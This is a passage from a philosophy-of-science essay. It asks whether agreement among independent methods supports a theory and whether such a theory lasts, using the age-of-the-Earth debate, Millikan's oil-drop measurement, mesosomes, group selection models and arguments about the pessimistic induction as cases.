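This fits well with the formula for shared failure. A shared failure is one rival explanation of why the methods agree, and a new method that would not suffer from it reduces c. Schupbach's account also gives practical advice that the formula does not, which is to list the explanations still open and choose a method that would distinguish between them. But a scientist can only list explanations she has thought of.

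### Agreement among models

The argument from coincidence also requires that the methods would probably agree if their shared result were true. Harris argues that agreement among idealised models often doesn't meet this requirement. A person's weight causes the readings on her bathroom scales, so if she weighs 300 pounds, the scales are likely to agree. A fact about the world does not cause a model's result in this way. If several models contain different false assumptions, they may be unlikely to agree even when their shared result is true. The likelihood ratio may then be low because agreement was improbable whether or not the result was true.

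*Derivational Robustness and Independence* accepts much of this criticism but distinguishes between raising confidence a little and justifying high confidence. In its example, an economist gets the same result whether she assumes that the cost of transport rises in a straight line with distance or that part of the cargo melts away on the journey like an iceberg. She now knows that neither assumption is responsible for the result, which gives her slightly more reason to credit the causes she is studying. But both versions assume that transport costs more over longer distances. To be highly confident, she would have to show that the result doesn't depend on any false assumption that the models share.

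Schupbach thought his account applied to models as well as experiments. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, accepts it for Brownian movement but argues that it fails when models make incompatible assumptions about the same thing. Her main example is climate sensitivity, how much the Earth would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Suppose two models both put it above 2 °C but represent clouds in incompatible ways. They would agree because the result is true only if both models were also good enough to detect it other than by luck.

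Harris argues that if the treatment of clouds affects whether a model is good enough, at most one of the two models can be good enough, so the explanation is false. If the treatment makes no difference, the second model was bound to agree with the first, so its agreement rules nothing out. She concludes that Schupbach's account cannot help a scientist who believes either of these things or does not know which to believe.

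The last step seems mistaken. A scientist who doesn't know whether the clouds matter must allow that both models may be good enough, but also that the first result may have come from that model's particular treatment of clouds. If it did, the second model would probably have given a different result, so when it gives the same one, she has some reason to dismiss the worry. A more practical objection, which Harris credits to Ryan O'Loughlin, is that real climate models differ in so many ways at once that their agreement rarely rules out any one explanation.

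Harris suggests another reason why agreement among models might count. Suppose exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder and everyone else will guess or lie. The more people name the same suspect, the more likely it is that the witness is among them. For example, if there are ten people, the witness is truthful and the others name suspects at random, then after seven have named the same man there is a 70% chance that one of the seven is the witness. Similarly, the more models agree, the more likely it is that at least one of them is adequate. But a modeller doesn't know how many candidate models there are, or whether any of them is adequate. Harris accepts that the argument works only if the models cover a good part of the range of plausible ones.

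### Allowing for theories nobody has thought of

Even if scientists rule out every rival they know of, the catch-all hypothesis remains. Suppose that they give their theory a probability of 0.6, its known rivals 0.3 and the catch-all 0.1. Several methods then agree, exactly as the theory predicts, and the agreement excludes all the known rivals. If the scientists ignored the catch-all, they would now be certain of their theory. If they include it, the theory's probability is

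0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1u)

where u is the probability of the agreement if the catch-all is true.

| Probability of the agreement under the catch-all (u) | Theory afterwards | Catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

If an unknown theory would predict the agreement as well as the theory being tested does, the catch-all also becomes more probable, because it gains a share of the probability that the known rivals lost. If the unknown theory predicted the results of further methods equally well, the theory being tested would stay at 86% however many of those methods agreed.

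Nobody can calculate u, and it can be large. For Newton's evidence about the planets, it should have been close to 1, because general relativity would have predicted almost all of that evidence too. The figure of 0.1 for the catch-all is also a guess. If it were 0.3, with the theory starting at 0.5 and the known rivals at 0.2, the theory's probability could end up at only 63%.

The outlook is better for a claim that may outlast the theory it belongs to. Some of the unknown theories included in the catch-all would keep the claim. In the 1880s nobody had thought of quantum theory, which later replaced much of the kinetic theory of gases but kept molecules and Avogadro's number. Suppose that, in the first example, theories that keep a certain claim make up 0.08 of the catch-all's 0.1, and that every unknown theory would predict the agreement perfectly. The theory still ends up at 86%, but the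 claim reaches

(0.6 + 0.08) / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 97%

Scientists cannot know in advance how to divide the catch-all in this way. They can only expect a claim with less content to be compatible with more of the theories they have not thought of. A physicist in the 1880s therefore had more reason to expect that later theories would include molecules than that they would include molecules that behave like hard spheres.

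## How different methods come to agree on a false result

By the 1880s most British physicists and geologists agreed that the Earth was roughly 100 million years old or younger. They based this estimate on the Earth's heat, the Sun's heat, the Moon's orbit and the thickness of the rocks, which seem to have little in common. The Earth is in fact about 4.5 billion years old.

### The age of the Earth

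The agreement began with the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who published his first full estimate in the early 1860s. He assumed that the Earth had started as a uniformly hot ball and had since lost heat only by conduction, as a hot brick does. The outside of such a ball cools first. At the beginning the temperature rises very steeply with depth, and the rise becomes gentler as the cool layer thickens, so the present rise shows how long the cooling has lasted:

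t = T₀² / (π κ G²)

Here t is the age, T₀ is how much hotter the ball was at first than its surface is now, G is how fast the temperature rises with depth, and κ measures how quickly heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T₀ to be about 3,900 °C, from experiments on melting rock, and G to be 36 °C per kilometre. With κ at about 37 square metres a year,

t = 3,900² / (π × 37 × 0.036²) ≈ 100 million years

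The measurements were uncertain, so Kelvin allowed anything from 24 to 400 million years, as American Scientist (2007) explains.

Kelvin's second argument concerned the Sun. The only plausible source of its energy he knew of was gravity, which releases heat when matter falls together. He calculated that this could have kept the Sun shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. His third argument relied on the fact that tides gradually slow the Earth's rotation. A molten planet bulges more at the equator the faster it spins, so an Earth that had solidified much earlier would have kept a larger bulge than it has today. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, reports that Kelvin considered the third argument the least exact.

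The match between Kelvin's estimated ages for the Earth and the Sun probably increased his confidence, but his range for the Earth was so wide that a second estimate could easily fall inside it. The two figures were also wrong for different reasons. The Sun gets its energy from nuclear fusion, which nobody had then conceived of. For the Earth, Kelvin assumed that heat moves only by conduction, when hot rock deep inside also flows very slowly and carries heat upwards. American Scientist shows that his ignorance of radioactivity, which many people blame, made little difference to his answer. Radioactivity does heat the Earth, but in 100 million years conduction can draw heat from only about the outer 100 kilometres, and most of the radioactive heat comes from deeper down.

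John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the mistake in 1894. After failing to persuade Kelvin privately, he published his objection in *Nature* in January 1895. Perry supposed that only the top 50 kilometres or so of the Earth are solid and that everything below can flow. The flow would keep bringing heat to the bottom of the solid layer, so the steep rise in temperature with depth near the surface would last much longer. The measurements would then fit an age of 2 or 3 billion years.

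Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that the Earth is as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock could be rigid from day to day and still flow over a billion years. Kelvin himself liked to demonstrate the same behaviour with shoemaker's wax. Bullets he placed on a layer of hard wax sank through it within a year, while corks underneath rose to the top. His argument from the tides also assumed a rigid Earth, so Perry's objection threatened two of his three estimates.

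In his published reply, Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, Kelvin answered another of Perry's suggestions, that rock conducts heat better when it is hot. He had tested slate and sandstone and found that the opposite was probably true. He ended by quoting the geologist Clarence King, who had put the Earth's age at 24 million years and thought that "the concordance of results between the ages of sun and earth" strengthened the case. Yet Kelvin had already admitted in a letter to Perry that the evidence from underground heat alone might allow an age of 4,000 million years. He told Perry that the Sun still limited the Earth's age to a few score million years, so he was defending one mistaken estimate with another. The geologist James Croll had pointed out in 1877 that physicists' failure to think of another source of energy for the Sun did not prove that there was none.

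Geologists had their own methods, but many of them adjusted their results to Kelvin's. A common approach was to divide the total thickness of the sedimentary rocks by the rate at which sediment builds up. Samuel Haughton used a thickness of 177,200 feet in 1878. He assumed that rivers spread their sediment over the whole ocean floor, which made it build up by one foot in 8,616 years. This gives

177,200 × 8,616 ≈ 1.5 billion years

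Haughton then divided the result by ten, without explanation, and published 153 million years. Two years later Alfred Russel Wallace used the same thickness and rate of erosion, but assumed that the sediment settles in a narrow strip along the coast, and got 28 million years. Since the method can give either 1.5 billion or 28 million years from the same data, it cannot confirm anyone's estimate.

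T. Mellard Reade argued in the 1870s for at least 526 million years. By 1893 he had lowered his estimate to 95 million, partly because of new evidence about the ocean floor, and he was pleased that this agreed with the geologist Archibald Geikie's figure of 100 million. But Burchfield points out that Geikie had taken his figure from Kelvin.

The physicist Peter Guthrie Tait and the astronomer Simon Newcomb both estimated the Earth's age at about 10 million years, and for two decades people cited their agreement as confirmation. But each rejected the other's main reason for the figure. Tait relied on the cooling of the Earth and thought the Sun could have shone for 100 million years, while Newcomb relied on the Sun and thought the Earth's crust might have solidified 1,000 million years ago.

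| Evidence | Estimate, in millions of years | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling of the Earth (Kelvin) | 24 to 400, later about 24 | Heat also moves by the flow of rock |
| Heat of the Sun (Kelvin) | At most 100, later about 20 | The Sun runs on nuclear fusion |
| Tides and the Moon's orbit (George Darwin, 1879) | At least 54 to 57 | Others treated a minimum as evidence for a maximum |
| Thickness of sediment (Haughton, Wallace, Reade) | 28 to 153 | The rates were largely guesses |
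| Salt in the ocean (John Joly, 1899) | 90 to 99 | Sodium leaves the ocean as well as entering it |

Joly divided the sodium in the sea by the amount that rivers add each year. Because sodium also returns to the rocks, he had really estimated how long it stays in the water.

In 1907 the chemist Bertram Boltwood used the decay of uranium into lead to date minerals, and got ages from 410 million to 2.2 billion years. Joly rejected such results with the usual argument from coincidence, that the geological estimates were very unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction and by nearly the same amount. But the method he rejected turned out to be right. Tracing where each geological estimate came from would have shown that several geologists already knew the answer they were expected to get.

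### The charge of the electron

Anyone can find Haughton's division by ten in his published calculation. Adjustment is much harder to detect when an experimenter only decides which errors to look for and when to stop looking.

The usual example is Robert Millikan's measurement of the charge of the electron, e. Millikan timed charged oil drops as they fell through air and as an electric field pulled them up again. To get the charge he needed the weight of each drop, and he calculated its radius a from its speed of fall v by Stokes's law:

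a² = 9 η v / (2 g Δ)

where η is the viscosity of air, g the acceleration due to gravity and Δ the difference in density between oil and air. The weight depends on a³, so the calculated charge depends on η to the power 3/2. If the viscosity is 0.4% too low, every charge comes out about 0.6% too low, however many drops the experimenter times.

NIST, the American standards institute, gives Millikan's final value for the electron's charge, from 1917, as 4.774 ± 0.002 in the units of the time, or about 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹, so his error was about 15 times the uncertainty he stated. The American Institute of Physics's history site attributes most of the error to a plausible but wrong value for the viscosity of air. Millikan had written in 1911 that only the measurement of viscosity limited his accuracy, so other physicists knew which number to check.

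They found the error by a method that did not involve air. X-rays reflect from a crystal at angles that depend on their wavelength and on the distance between the atoms. At first physicists calculated this distance using Millikan's charge, so their wavelengths contained his error too. In the 1920s they learned to measure X-ray wavelengths with ruled gratings, which are surfaces with fine parallel lines a known distance apart. They could then work out the distance between atoms, and from it Avogadro's number. In rock salt, where neighbouring atoms are a distance d apart,

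N = M / (2 ρ d³)

where M is the mass of a gram-molecule of salt and ρ is its density. Dividing 96,500 coulombs by N gives the charge of the electron.

The physicist Richard Feynman made the episode famous in a 1974 lecture. He said the accepted value rose slowly after Millikan because experimenters looked harder for mistakes when their result was far above his than when it was close to it. The values in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* look more like a jump caused by a new method than a slow climb. Raymond Birge's 1929 survey of the constants still gave 1.591. An X-ray measurement in the same year gave 1.599, with an uncertainty wide enough to include the modern value but not Millikan's. The next X-ray value, in 1931, was 1.603, and three more in 1935 were between 1.602 and 1.603.

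There is better evidence that physicists in general have been too confident. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2012, first published in 1986) compared old measurements of physical constants with later, better ones and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. For example, several measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s gave similar results, and in 1941 Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres a second, give or take 4, which is more than 16 too low.

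Such a record doesn't prove that anyone adjusted a result, because stated uncertainties can be too small for a simpler reason. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, noted that a laboratory often bases its stated error on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such readings can agree closely and all be wrong, like repeated readings from one faulty bathroom scale. This explains why each laboratory was overconfident, but not why different laboratories made errors of about the same size in the same direction. Adjustment towards an accepted value could explain that.

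Experimenters can prevent adjustment by hiding the answer from themselves. In the 1930s Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass without knowing one important angle in his apparatus. His machinist had set the angle only approximately, and Dunnington didn't measure it exactly until he had finished everything else, so he couldn't tell before then whether he was close to the accepted value. The same precaution would have made any agreement with Millikan more informative, though it would not have corrected his value for the viscosity of air.

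### Mesosomes in bacteria

Several methods can also agree because they all damage the specimen in the same way. Electron microscopes work in a vacuum, so biologists in the 1950s had to prepare bacteria before viewing them. They treated the cells with a chemical fixative, such as osmium tetroxide, then removed the water, set the cells in plastic and cut thin slices. From 1953 onwards, the slices showed pouches of folded membrane, which biologists later named mesosomes. They suggested that mesosomes helped bacteria to divide, copy their DNA or produce energy.

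Biologists also saw mesosomes in stained whole cells and in cells they had frozen and split open. Biochemists thought they had separated mesosomes from the rest of the cell. But many of these methods began with a fixative or some other harsh treatment. From about 1970 several groups froze bacteria without fixing them first, and saw few mesosomes or none. When they used a fixative before freezing, mesosomes were common again. By the mid-1980s most biologists had concluded that the preparation was folding the membrane.

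The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that this episode counts against robustness as a guide to what is real. Several methods showed mesosomes and later several did not, and he thought comparing the methods could not have told biologists which to believe. Sylvia Culp replied a year later that robustness gave the right answer once biologists had all the evidence. In her view, the results without mesosomes came from a more independent set of techniques, while mesosomes appeared only after particular treatments.

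Hudson, who also doubted that robustness mattered in Perrin's case, disagreed with both of them. He argued that biologists had decided which procedure was most reliable, chiefly by asking which disturbed the cell least, and had believed its results rather than comparing how many methods supported each view.

Hudson is probably right about the reasoning of many of the biologists, but they still needed evidence that freezing did not destroy mesosomes. They had some, because mesosomes survived freezing in cells that had been fixed first. A defender of mesosomes could answer that the fixative had protected them, so it helped that biologists also froze and viewed unfixed cells in several ways, none of which showed the large mesosomes of the earlier pictures. One of these methods, in 1983, used slices that were still frozen and full of water. To this extent Culp was right that agreement mattered,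 though all these methods depended on freezing.

Culp required independent methods to rest on different theories. In a chapter of the book by Soler and colleagues, Jacob Stegenga objects that theories are too broad a unit, and that methods need only differ in the assumptions that scientists have reason to doubt. His criterion fits the mesosome well. A stained slice and a split frozen cell produce images in very different ways, but a biologist using either method may be assuming that the fixative left the membrane unchanged. Biologists could have tested that assumption in the 1950s by varying the strength of the fixative and counting the mesosomes. However, Stegenga admits that he knows of no general way to tell which assumptions are doubtful, and few people doubted Kelvin's assumption that the Earth was rigid until Perry did.

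### Models of group selection

A trait can spread because it helps individuals to reproduce. Biologists have long disagreed about whether a trait can also spread through group selection, in which groups that have it do better than other groups, even if it puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group. By the late 1970s, group selection was possible in a dozen mathematical models, but nearly all of them implied that it would matter only in rare circumstances.

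Michael Wade tested group selection in flour beetles by keeping many separate populations and choosing which of them would found the next ones. Group selection had a large effect, and over a wide range of conditions it overcame individual selection in the opposite direction. In a 1978 review of the models of group selection, which Wimsatt describes in his paper in Soler and colleagues, Wade found five unrealistic assumptions that many of the models shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of the five assumptions, and five models contained them all.

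One of these assumptions was that the members of all the groups mix before they form new ones. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another carry a helpful trait. If everyone mixes, about 50% of each new group will carry it, which leaves almost no difference for group selection to act on. If each group instead divides to form new ones, the difference remains. Another assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how many new groups they produce, although biologists had known since Darwin's time that differences in reproduction usually matter more. The modellers also assumed that a single gene controls the trait, whereas Wade's experiments involved traits that depend on several genes.

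The modellers included supporters of group selection as well as sceptics, so a wish to reach the same conclusion can't explain why they made the same assumptions. Wimsatt blames biologists' habit of explaining wholes by their parts and seeing a group as only a collection of individuals, which made it natural to simplify what happens between groups. If he is right, people with opposing views can still share a bias, so their disagreement doesn't by itself make their models independent.

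The agreement among the twelve models gave little reason to believe their conclusion about nature, and biologists could have seen this before any experiment by comparing the models' assumptions. The conclusion may still be correct. Wade's results do not show that group selection is common in nature, where no experimenter chooses which groups will reproduce.

### When methods disagree

In each of these cases, a conflicting result helped to expose the mistake. Stegenga thinks that such conflict, or discordance, is normal in science. He argues that historians and philosophers tend to study successes such as Perrin's, and that in hindsight they can easily leave out the evidence that did not fit.

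His example is how influenza spreads. Many doctors thought it spread through close contact, because outbreaks were less scattered than they would expect from an airborne virus and hospital staff rarely caught it unless they had cared closely for a patient. Many virologists and specialists in workplace health thought it could also travel through the air. They cited a case in which an aircraft stood on the ground for several hours with one infected passenger, and investigators later used the seating plan to trace how the virus had spread. Prisoners who volunteered for experiments in the 1960s breathed in the virus through filters that let through particles of different sizes. Mathematical models of sneezes also suggested that airborne infection was fairly likely.

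Stegenga mainly argues that scientists have no agreed rule for combining such different kinds of evidence. They would have to judge each study's quality, its relevance to the question, the strength of its result and its fit with the other studies, and then decide how much weight to give each of these. Medical researchers rank types of study, with randomised trials at the top, but they can't use this ranking to weigh evidence from an aircraft against evidence from a model of a sneeze. Stegenga says scientists hardly need a philosopher to tell them that agreement among several methods is good news. When the methods conflict, appealing to robustness doesn't help, and the problem arises from having many methods.

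Stegenga accepts that robustness, by definition, concerns only agreement, so cases of conflict are irrelevant to it. But he argues that this makes robustness less useful, because scientists most need guidance in difficult cases. That seems fair, though his claim that evidence usually conflicts is less secure. He acknowledges that this is an empirical claim and that the influenza case only illustrates it. Nobody has counted how often methods conflict across the sciences.

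Stegenga also gives too little credit to what scientists learn by resolving a conflict. When two careful methods disagree, at least one depends on a false assumption, and the size and direction of the difference can help to identify it. The X-ray value for the charge of the electron was higher than the oil-drop value, as it would be if Millikan's figure for the viscosity of air was too low. Physicists measured the viscosity again, and in 1936 Gunnar Kellström used a new figure to get a charge of 1.607 ± 0.004, consistent with the X-ray results. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, suggests thinking of accuracy as something scientists achieve gradually by correcting errors, since they can never compare a measurement directly with the true value.

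Agreement that follows a resolved conflict can be stronger evidence than agreement from the start, because the conflict shows that the methods can disagree. But a conflict can remain partly unexplained, as when Perrin confirmed Einstein's formula without finding out what had gone wrong in Henri's experiment. Scientists can also remove a conflict too easily. Haughton reconciled his estimate of 1.5 billion years with Kelvin's 100 million by dividing his own by ten, apparently only because the answer then looked right. Kellström, by contrast, measured viscosity again, and his result could have matched Millikan's and left the conflict unresolved.

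## Whether theories supported by converging methods have lasted

Agreement among methods misled scientists about the age of the Earth and about mesosomes, but led them to the right value for Avogadro's number. These few examples cannot show how often claims with such support last. Whewell's own examples provide a test of his view that consilience had never supported a false hypothesis, because physicists have since replaced the two theories he relied on most.

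### What became of Whewell's best examples

Astronomers used Newton's inverse-square law of gravitation successfully for two centuries, but Mercury did not quite fit. The point of its orbit nearest the Sun moves slowly round, by about 574 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for 531 of these. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted the position of Neptune, suggested in 1859 that unseen matter near the Sun, perhaps another planet, caused the rest, but nobody ever found it. Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with general relativity, which adds a further turn on each orbit of

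6π G M / (c² a (1 − e²))

radians. Here G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the average of the planet's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury the extra turn is 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds, which is the missing amount.

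The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* points out that Einstein took Newton's 531 arcseconds for granted. He insisted that his own theory give Newton's law as an approximation. Physicists therefore kept the inverse-square law for most purposes, and they still hold that whatever makes stones fall also keeps the Moon in its orbit. But they gave up the force and now explain falling by the curvature of space and time.

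The wave theory of light had a similar fate. By the 1830s it explained reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel, its main author, also worked out how much light a surface reflects. For light polarised in one direction, the height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one, is

sin(i − r) / sin(i + r)

where i is the angle at which the ray meets the glass and r the angle at which it continues inside, both measured from the perpendicular. A ray that meets ordinary glass at 45 degrees continues at about 28 degrees. The fraction is then 0.30, and the glass reflects the square of that, about 9% of the energy. Fresnel thought he was describing vibrations of the ether. Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism later gave the same formula for electric and magnetic fields, and physicists still use it although they have dropped the ether.

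Whewell was therefore wrong to expect either theory to last as a whole. But in both cases, the equations connecting different kinds of fact survived, at least as close approximations. Henri Poincaré concluded in 1900 that theories reveal only the relations between things, not the things themselves. His contemporary Ludwig Boltzmann thought more than equations could last, and scientists' continued acceptance of molecules supports him.

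### Laudan's list and Stanford's argument

The best-known evidence that theories do not last is Laudan's (1981) list, in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, of a dozen once-successful theories whose central objects or processes scientists no longer believe in. The list includes the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, phlogiston, caloric, spontaneous generation, and the ethers of optics and electromagnetism. Laudan guessed that there were half a dozen such theories for every successful one whose objects scientists still accept. Philosophers use the name "pessimistic induction" for the argument that present theories will probably fail as these did.

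Laudan admitted that a proper test would require "extensive sifting" of the historical record. He also chose his theories because they were successful and false, not because independent methods supported them. The humoral theory of medicine, which is on his list, explained illness by an imbalance of four bodily fluids, but doctors had no independent ways of measuring that imbalance. The ethers are much stronger counterexamples. Fresnel's theory led to the surprising and correct prediction of a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow, and Laudan recalls that Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. Caloric also helped to explain several kinds of fact, including how heat is conducted and what role heat plays in chemical reactions. So only a few of the dozen theories on the list count against agreement as a sign of stability.

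Agreement among methods can be a useful sign that a theory will last even if many theories it supported have failed. The philosopher Peter Lewis made this point about success in general. Suppose that only 20 of 1,000 theories are true, that all 20 succeed, and that 5% of the false ones also succeed. The 49 successful false theories then outnumber the 20 successful true ones, but only because so few theories were true to begin with. Success is still good evidence of truth, because it is twenty times as common among true theories as among false ones.

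Kyle Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives relies more on the record of scientists than on the record of theories. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors accepted, and he infers that today's scientists are probably failing to do so too. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that his argument works only if the new theory would be radically different from the old one, and general relativity kept much of Newton's theory.

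### Whether only the working parts survive

Realists usually reply to Laudan that the parts of a theory responsible for its success survive in later theories. Stanford objects that realists pick out those parts only in hindsight, and Psillos answers that scientists can identify them beforehand. For example, astronomers knew without Einstein's theory that 531 arcseconds per century of Mercury's perihelion precession came from the inverse-square law and the pull of the planets on one another.

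The ether is a harder case for realists. Vickers has suggested that a hypothesis deserves no credit for a prediction if it contributes only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Fresnel's assumption that the ether vibrates implies the weaker claim that something oscillates at right angles to the path of the light. That claim, together with certain conditions at the surface of the glass, gives his formula. But a wave with nothing to travel through would have made no sense to most physicists in the 1830s. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* (2022) argues more generally that the least a scientist needs to assume depends on her background knowledge. She may learn only from later research that an assumption was not essential.

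Vickers's rule may also remove too much. An even weaker assumption is that some unspecified quantity obeys Fresnel's equations, and if that is enough, realists can keep only the mathematics. Vickers raised this worry himself, though other realists deny that his rule has this consequence.

### Moving continents and the ether

Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, citing the shapes of their coastlines and the matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists disagreed. Laudan describes the geology of about 1920 to 1960 as a successful science, even though most geologists then believed that the continents did not move.

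New kinds of evidence then changed geologists' minds. Some rocks record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. In the 1950s geophysicists found that European and North American rocks of the same age pointed to different positions for the magnetic pole, and that most of the difference disappeared if the Atlantic had once been closed. In the 1960s they explained the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. New rock forms along a ridge in the middle of the ocean and moves away on both sides, and it records each reversal of the Earth's field. In parts of the North Atlantic, rock from the last reversal, about 780,000 years ago, lies roughly 8 kilometres from the ridge on each side. The ocean has therefore widened by

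16 km / 780,000 years ≈ 2 centimetres a year

Satellite measurements now show Europe and North America separating at about the rate estimated earlier from magnetism and the dating of rocks. The satellite measurements depend on neither, so they share few assumptions with the earlier estimate.

Geologists kept Wegener's claim that the continents move but dropped most of his explanation. He thought the continents pushed through the ocean floor and that Greenland was moving hundreds of times faster than it is.

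The evidence for the ether also came from different fields. In 1856 Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch compared two ways of measuring electric charge, and their result implied a speed of 310,740 kilometres a second. Maxwell showed that this should be the speed of electromagnetic waves. He quoted Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light, made with a rotating toothed wheel, as 314,858 kilometres a second, which is just over 1% higher. Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the ether, the same medium that causes electricity and magnetism. Physicists later abandoned the ether but kept the claim that light is an electromagnetic wave.

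These two measurements agreed more closely than most measurements of Avogadro's number, yet their agreement did little to support the ether. Both gave a speed, and Maxwell's theory predicts the same speed without the ether. The evidence that continents move was different, because satellite receivers in Europe and North America would not move apart if the continents stayed still.

A physicist in 1865 could have asked, without knowing any later theory, whether any experiment would have come out differently if light waves had needed no medium, though she might have found the question strange. Experiments that tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether tested it more directly. The most famous, by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887, found no such motion.

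### Whether recent theories are safer

Another reply to Laudan is that his examples are too old. Fahrbach (2011), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, estimates that at least 80% of all scientific work dates from after 1950. He measures this work mainly by the numbers of papers and scientists, which have doubled every 15 to 20 years. Scientists abandoned all the theories on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during the first 5% of all scientific work. The most successful theories have hardly changed since 1950, so Fahrbach argues that they will probably last.

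Brad Wray replied that scientists could have used the same argument in 1890 or 1950, shortly before some of their theories were abandoned. The mathematics of steady growth supports him. If the amount of work doubles every 20 years, then 87% of all the work done by 2009 came after 1950, and 87% of all the work done by 1890 came after 1831. Scientists at any date can therefore say that most of the work is recent.

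Fahrbach argues in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence* that the amount of evidence matters too, because today's best theories have passed far more tests, and better ones, than any theory that scientists later rejected. Atomic theory today has this advantage over caloric theory in 1800. But Fahrbach has to explain why the present level of success is enough to expect a theory to last, when scientists a century ago might have said the same about theirs. The number of papers is also a poor measure of independent support, since thousands of them may rely on the same instrument or background theory.

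Vickers relies instead on scientists' judgement, requiring 95% agreement in a large and diverse community. His examples of lasting claims in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) include that humans evolved from fish and that the Milky Way is a spiral galaxy.

Vickers's claim that his standard has a perfect record is hard to check, because nobody asked the physicists of 1880 whether the ether was a fact. Even if most would have said yes, Vickers can answer that physicists were then too few and mostly from Europe and North America. The demand for diversity is sensible, since most American geologists rejected continental drift while Alexander du Toit in South Africa was one of its leading defenders, and a worldwide poll might have shown less agreement that the continents were fixed. But if defenders of the standard can judge a community too small or too uniform after its claim has failed,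 no failure will count against the standard, so Vickers would need to fix the required size and diversity beforehand.

His proposal also leaves open whether agreement among methods predicts that a theory will last. Such agreement often produces consensus, so even if every consensus theory had lasted, that would not show how much the agreement contributed.

### Mizrahi's random samples

In *The pessimistic induction*, Moti Mizrahi (2013) tried to avoid hand-picked examples by searching four Oxford reference works for the word "theory" and drawing 40 of the 124 instances at random. He judged that scientists still accepted about 72% of these theories, had abandoned 15% and were debating the rest. Because the sample was only 40, the true share of abandoned theories could easily be anywhere from 6% to 30%.

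The choice of books is a bigger problem. A philosopher's blog post, *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015), points out that three of the four books describe present-day science and so are likely to leave out abandoned theories. The post adds that recent theories have had less time to run into contrary evidence.

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* (2016), Mizrahi drew another 40 cases from 1,046 entries, this time including objects and processes as well as theories. He counted 32 as accepted, 3 as abandoned and 5 as debated. Some of his judgements are doubtful. He put jumping genes among the debated cases, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. He counted the multiverse as debated in this sample but as current in another, from physics journals. Many of his accepted cases, such as "ionization energy" and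 "electric potential", are quantities that physicists define and measure, and are much less likely to fail than a theory about hidden causes.

Mizrahi also showed that words such as "oxygen" and "molecule" have stayed in use for two centuries, while "phlogiston" and "caloric" disappeared from scientific work. But a word can outlast the claim it once expressed. Physicists still speak of atoms, though they no longer think atoms are indivisible.

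His two random samples don't record whether independent methods agreed on a theory, so they can't show whether agreement predicts survival. The evidence from Laudan, Fahrbach and Vickers doesn't measure this either.

### How to measure whether agreement predicts survival

An invented example shows why famous cases are a poor guide. Suppose scientists made 200 claims a century ago, and several methods agreed on half of them. The table compares all 200 with the 49 that historians still write about.

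| | All: lasted | All: dropped | Share that lasted | Famous: lasted | Famous: dropped | Share that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods agreed | 60 | 40 | 60% | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| No such agreement | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5 | 10 | 33% |

In this example, agreement raises a claim's chance of lasting only from 50% to 60% among all claims, but seems to raise it from 33% to 88% among famous ones. The figures differ because the historians like to write about successes that had agreement, such as Perrin's, and failures that had little support, such as phlogiston. They write about half of the claims that had agreement and lasted, but only a tenth of those that had agreement and failed.

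A fair study would therefore have to choose its claims without knowing what became of them. A historian could draw sentences at random from textbooks and review articles of 1900, which would include many claims that are now forgotten. She could instead collect equal numbers of claims that lasted and that failed, as medical researchers compare patients with healthy people. But within each group she would have to choose claims without regard to whether the methods had agreed.

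Anyone testing this would also need a rule for counting methods. Two methods that share a doubtful assumption should count as one, and whoever does the counting should not know whether the claim survived. As *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning* recounts, Whewell said that the earlier theories of heat had lacked consilience, but he already knew that scientists had rejected them. The count should use only what scientists could have known at the time, because scientists today can't see the dependences between methods that later scientists will discover. The methods used to estimate the Earth's age would then count as several, as they seemed to be in the 1880s.

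The historian would have to write down each claim precisely before anyone judged whether it had survived. "Light is a wave in the ether" contains at least two claims, and a judge who could choose between them afterwards could record either a success or a failure. She would also have to say how accurate a claim must be. Newton's law survives if an error of one part in a million in a planet's motion is acceptable, but not if the claim was that the law is exact.

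Finally, she would need a comparison group of claims from the same fields and years that lacked agreement among methods. The two groups should be about equally specific, since a vague claim has fewer ways to fail, and equally important to later work, since scientists may keep an idea because so much depends on it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% survival at the usual significance level, she would need about 390 claims in each group. If the difference were between 50% and 80%, she would need about 40 in each.

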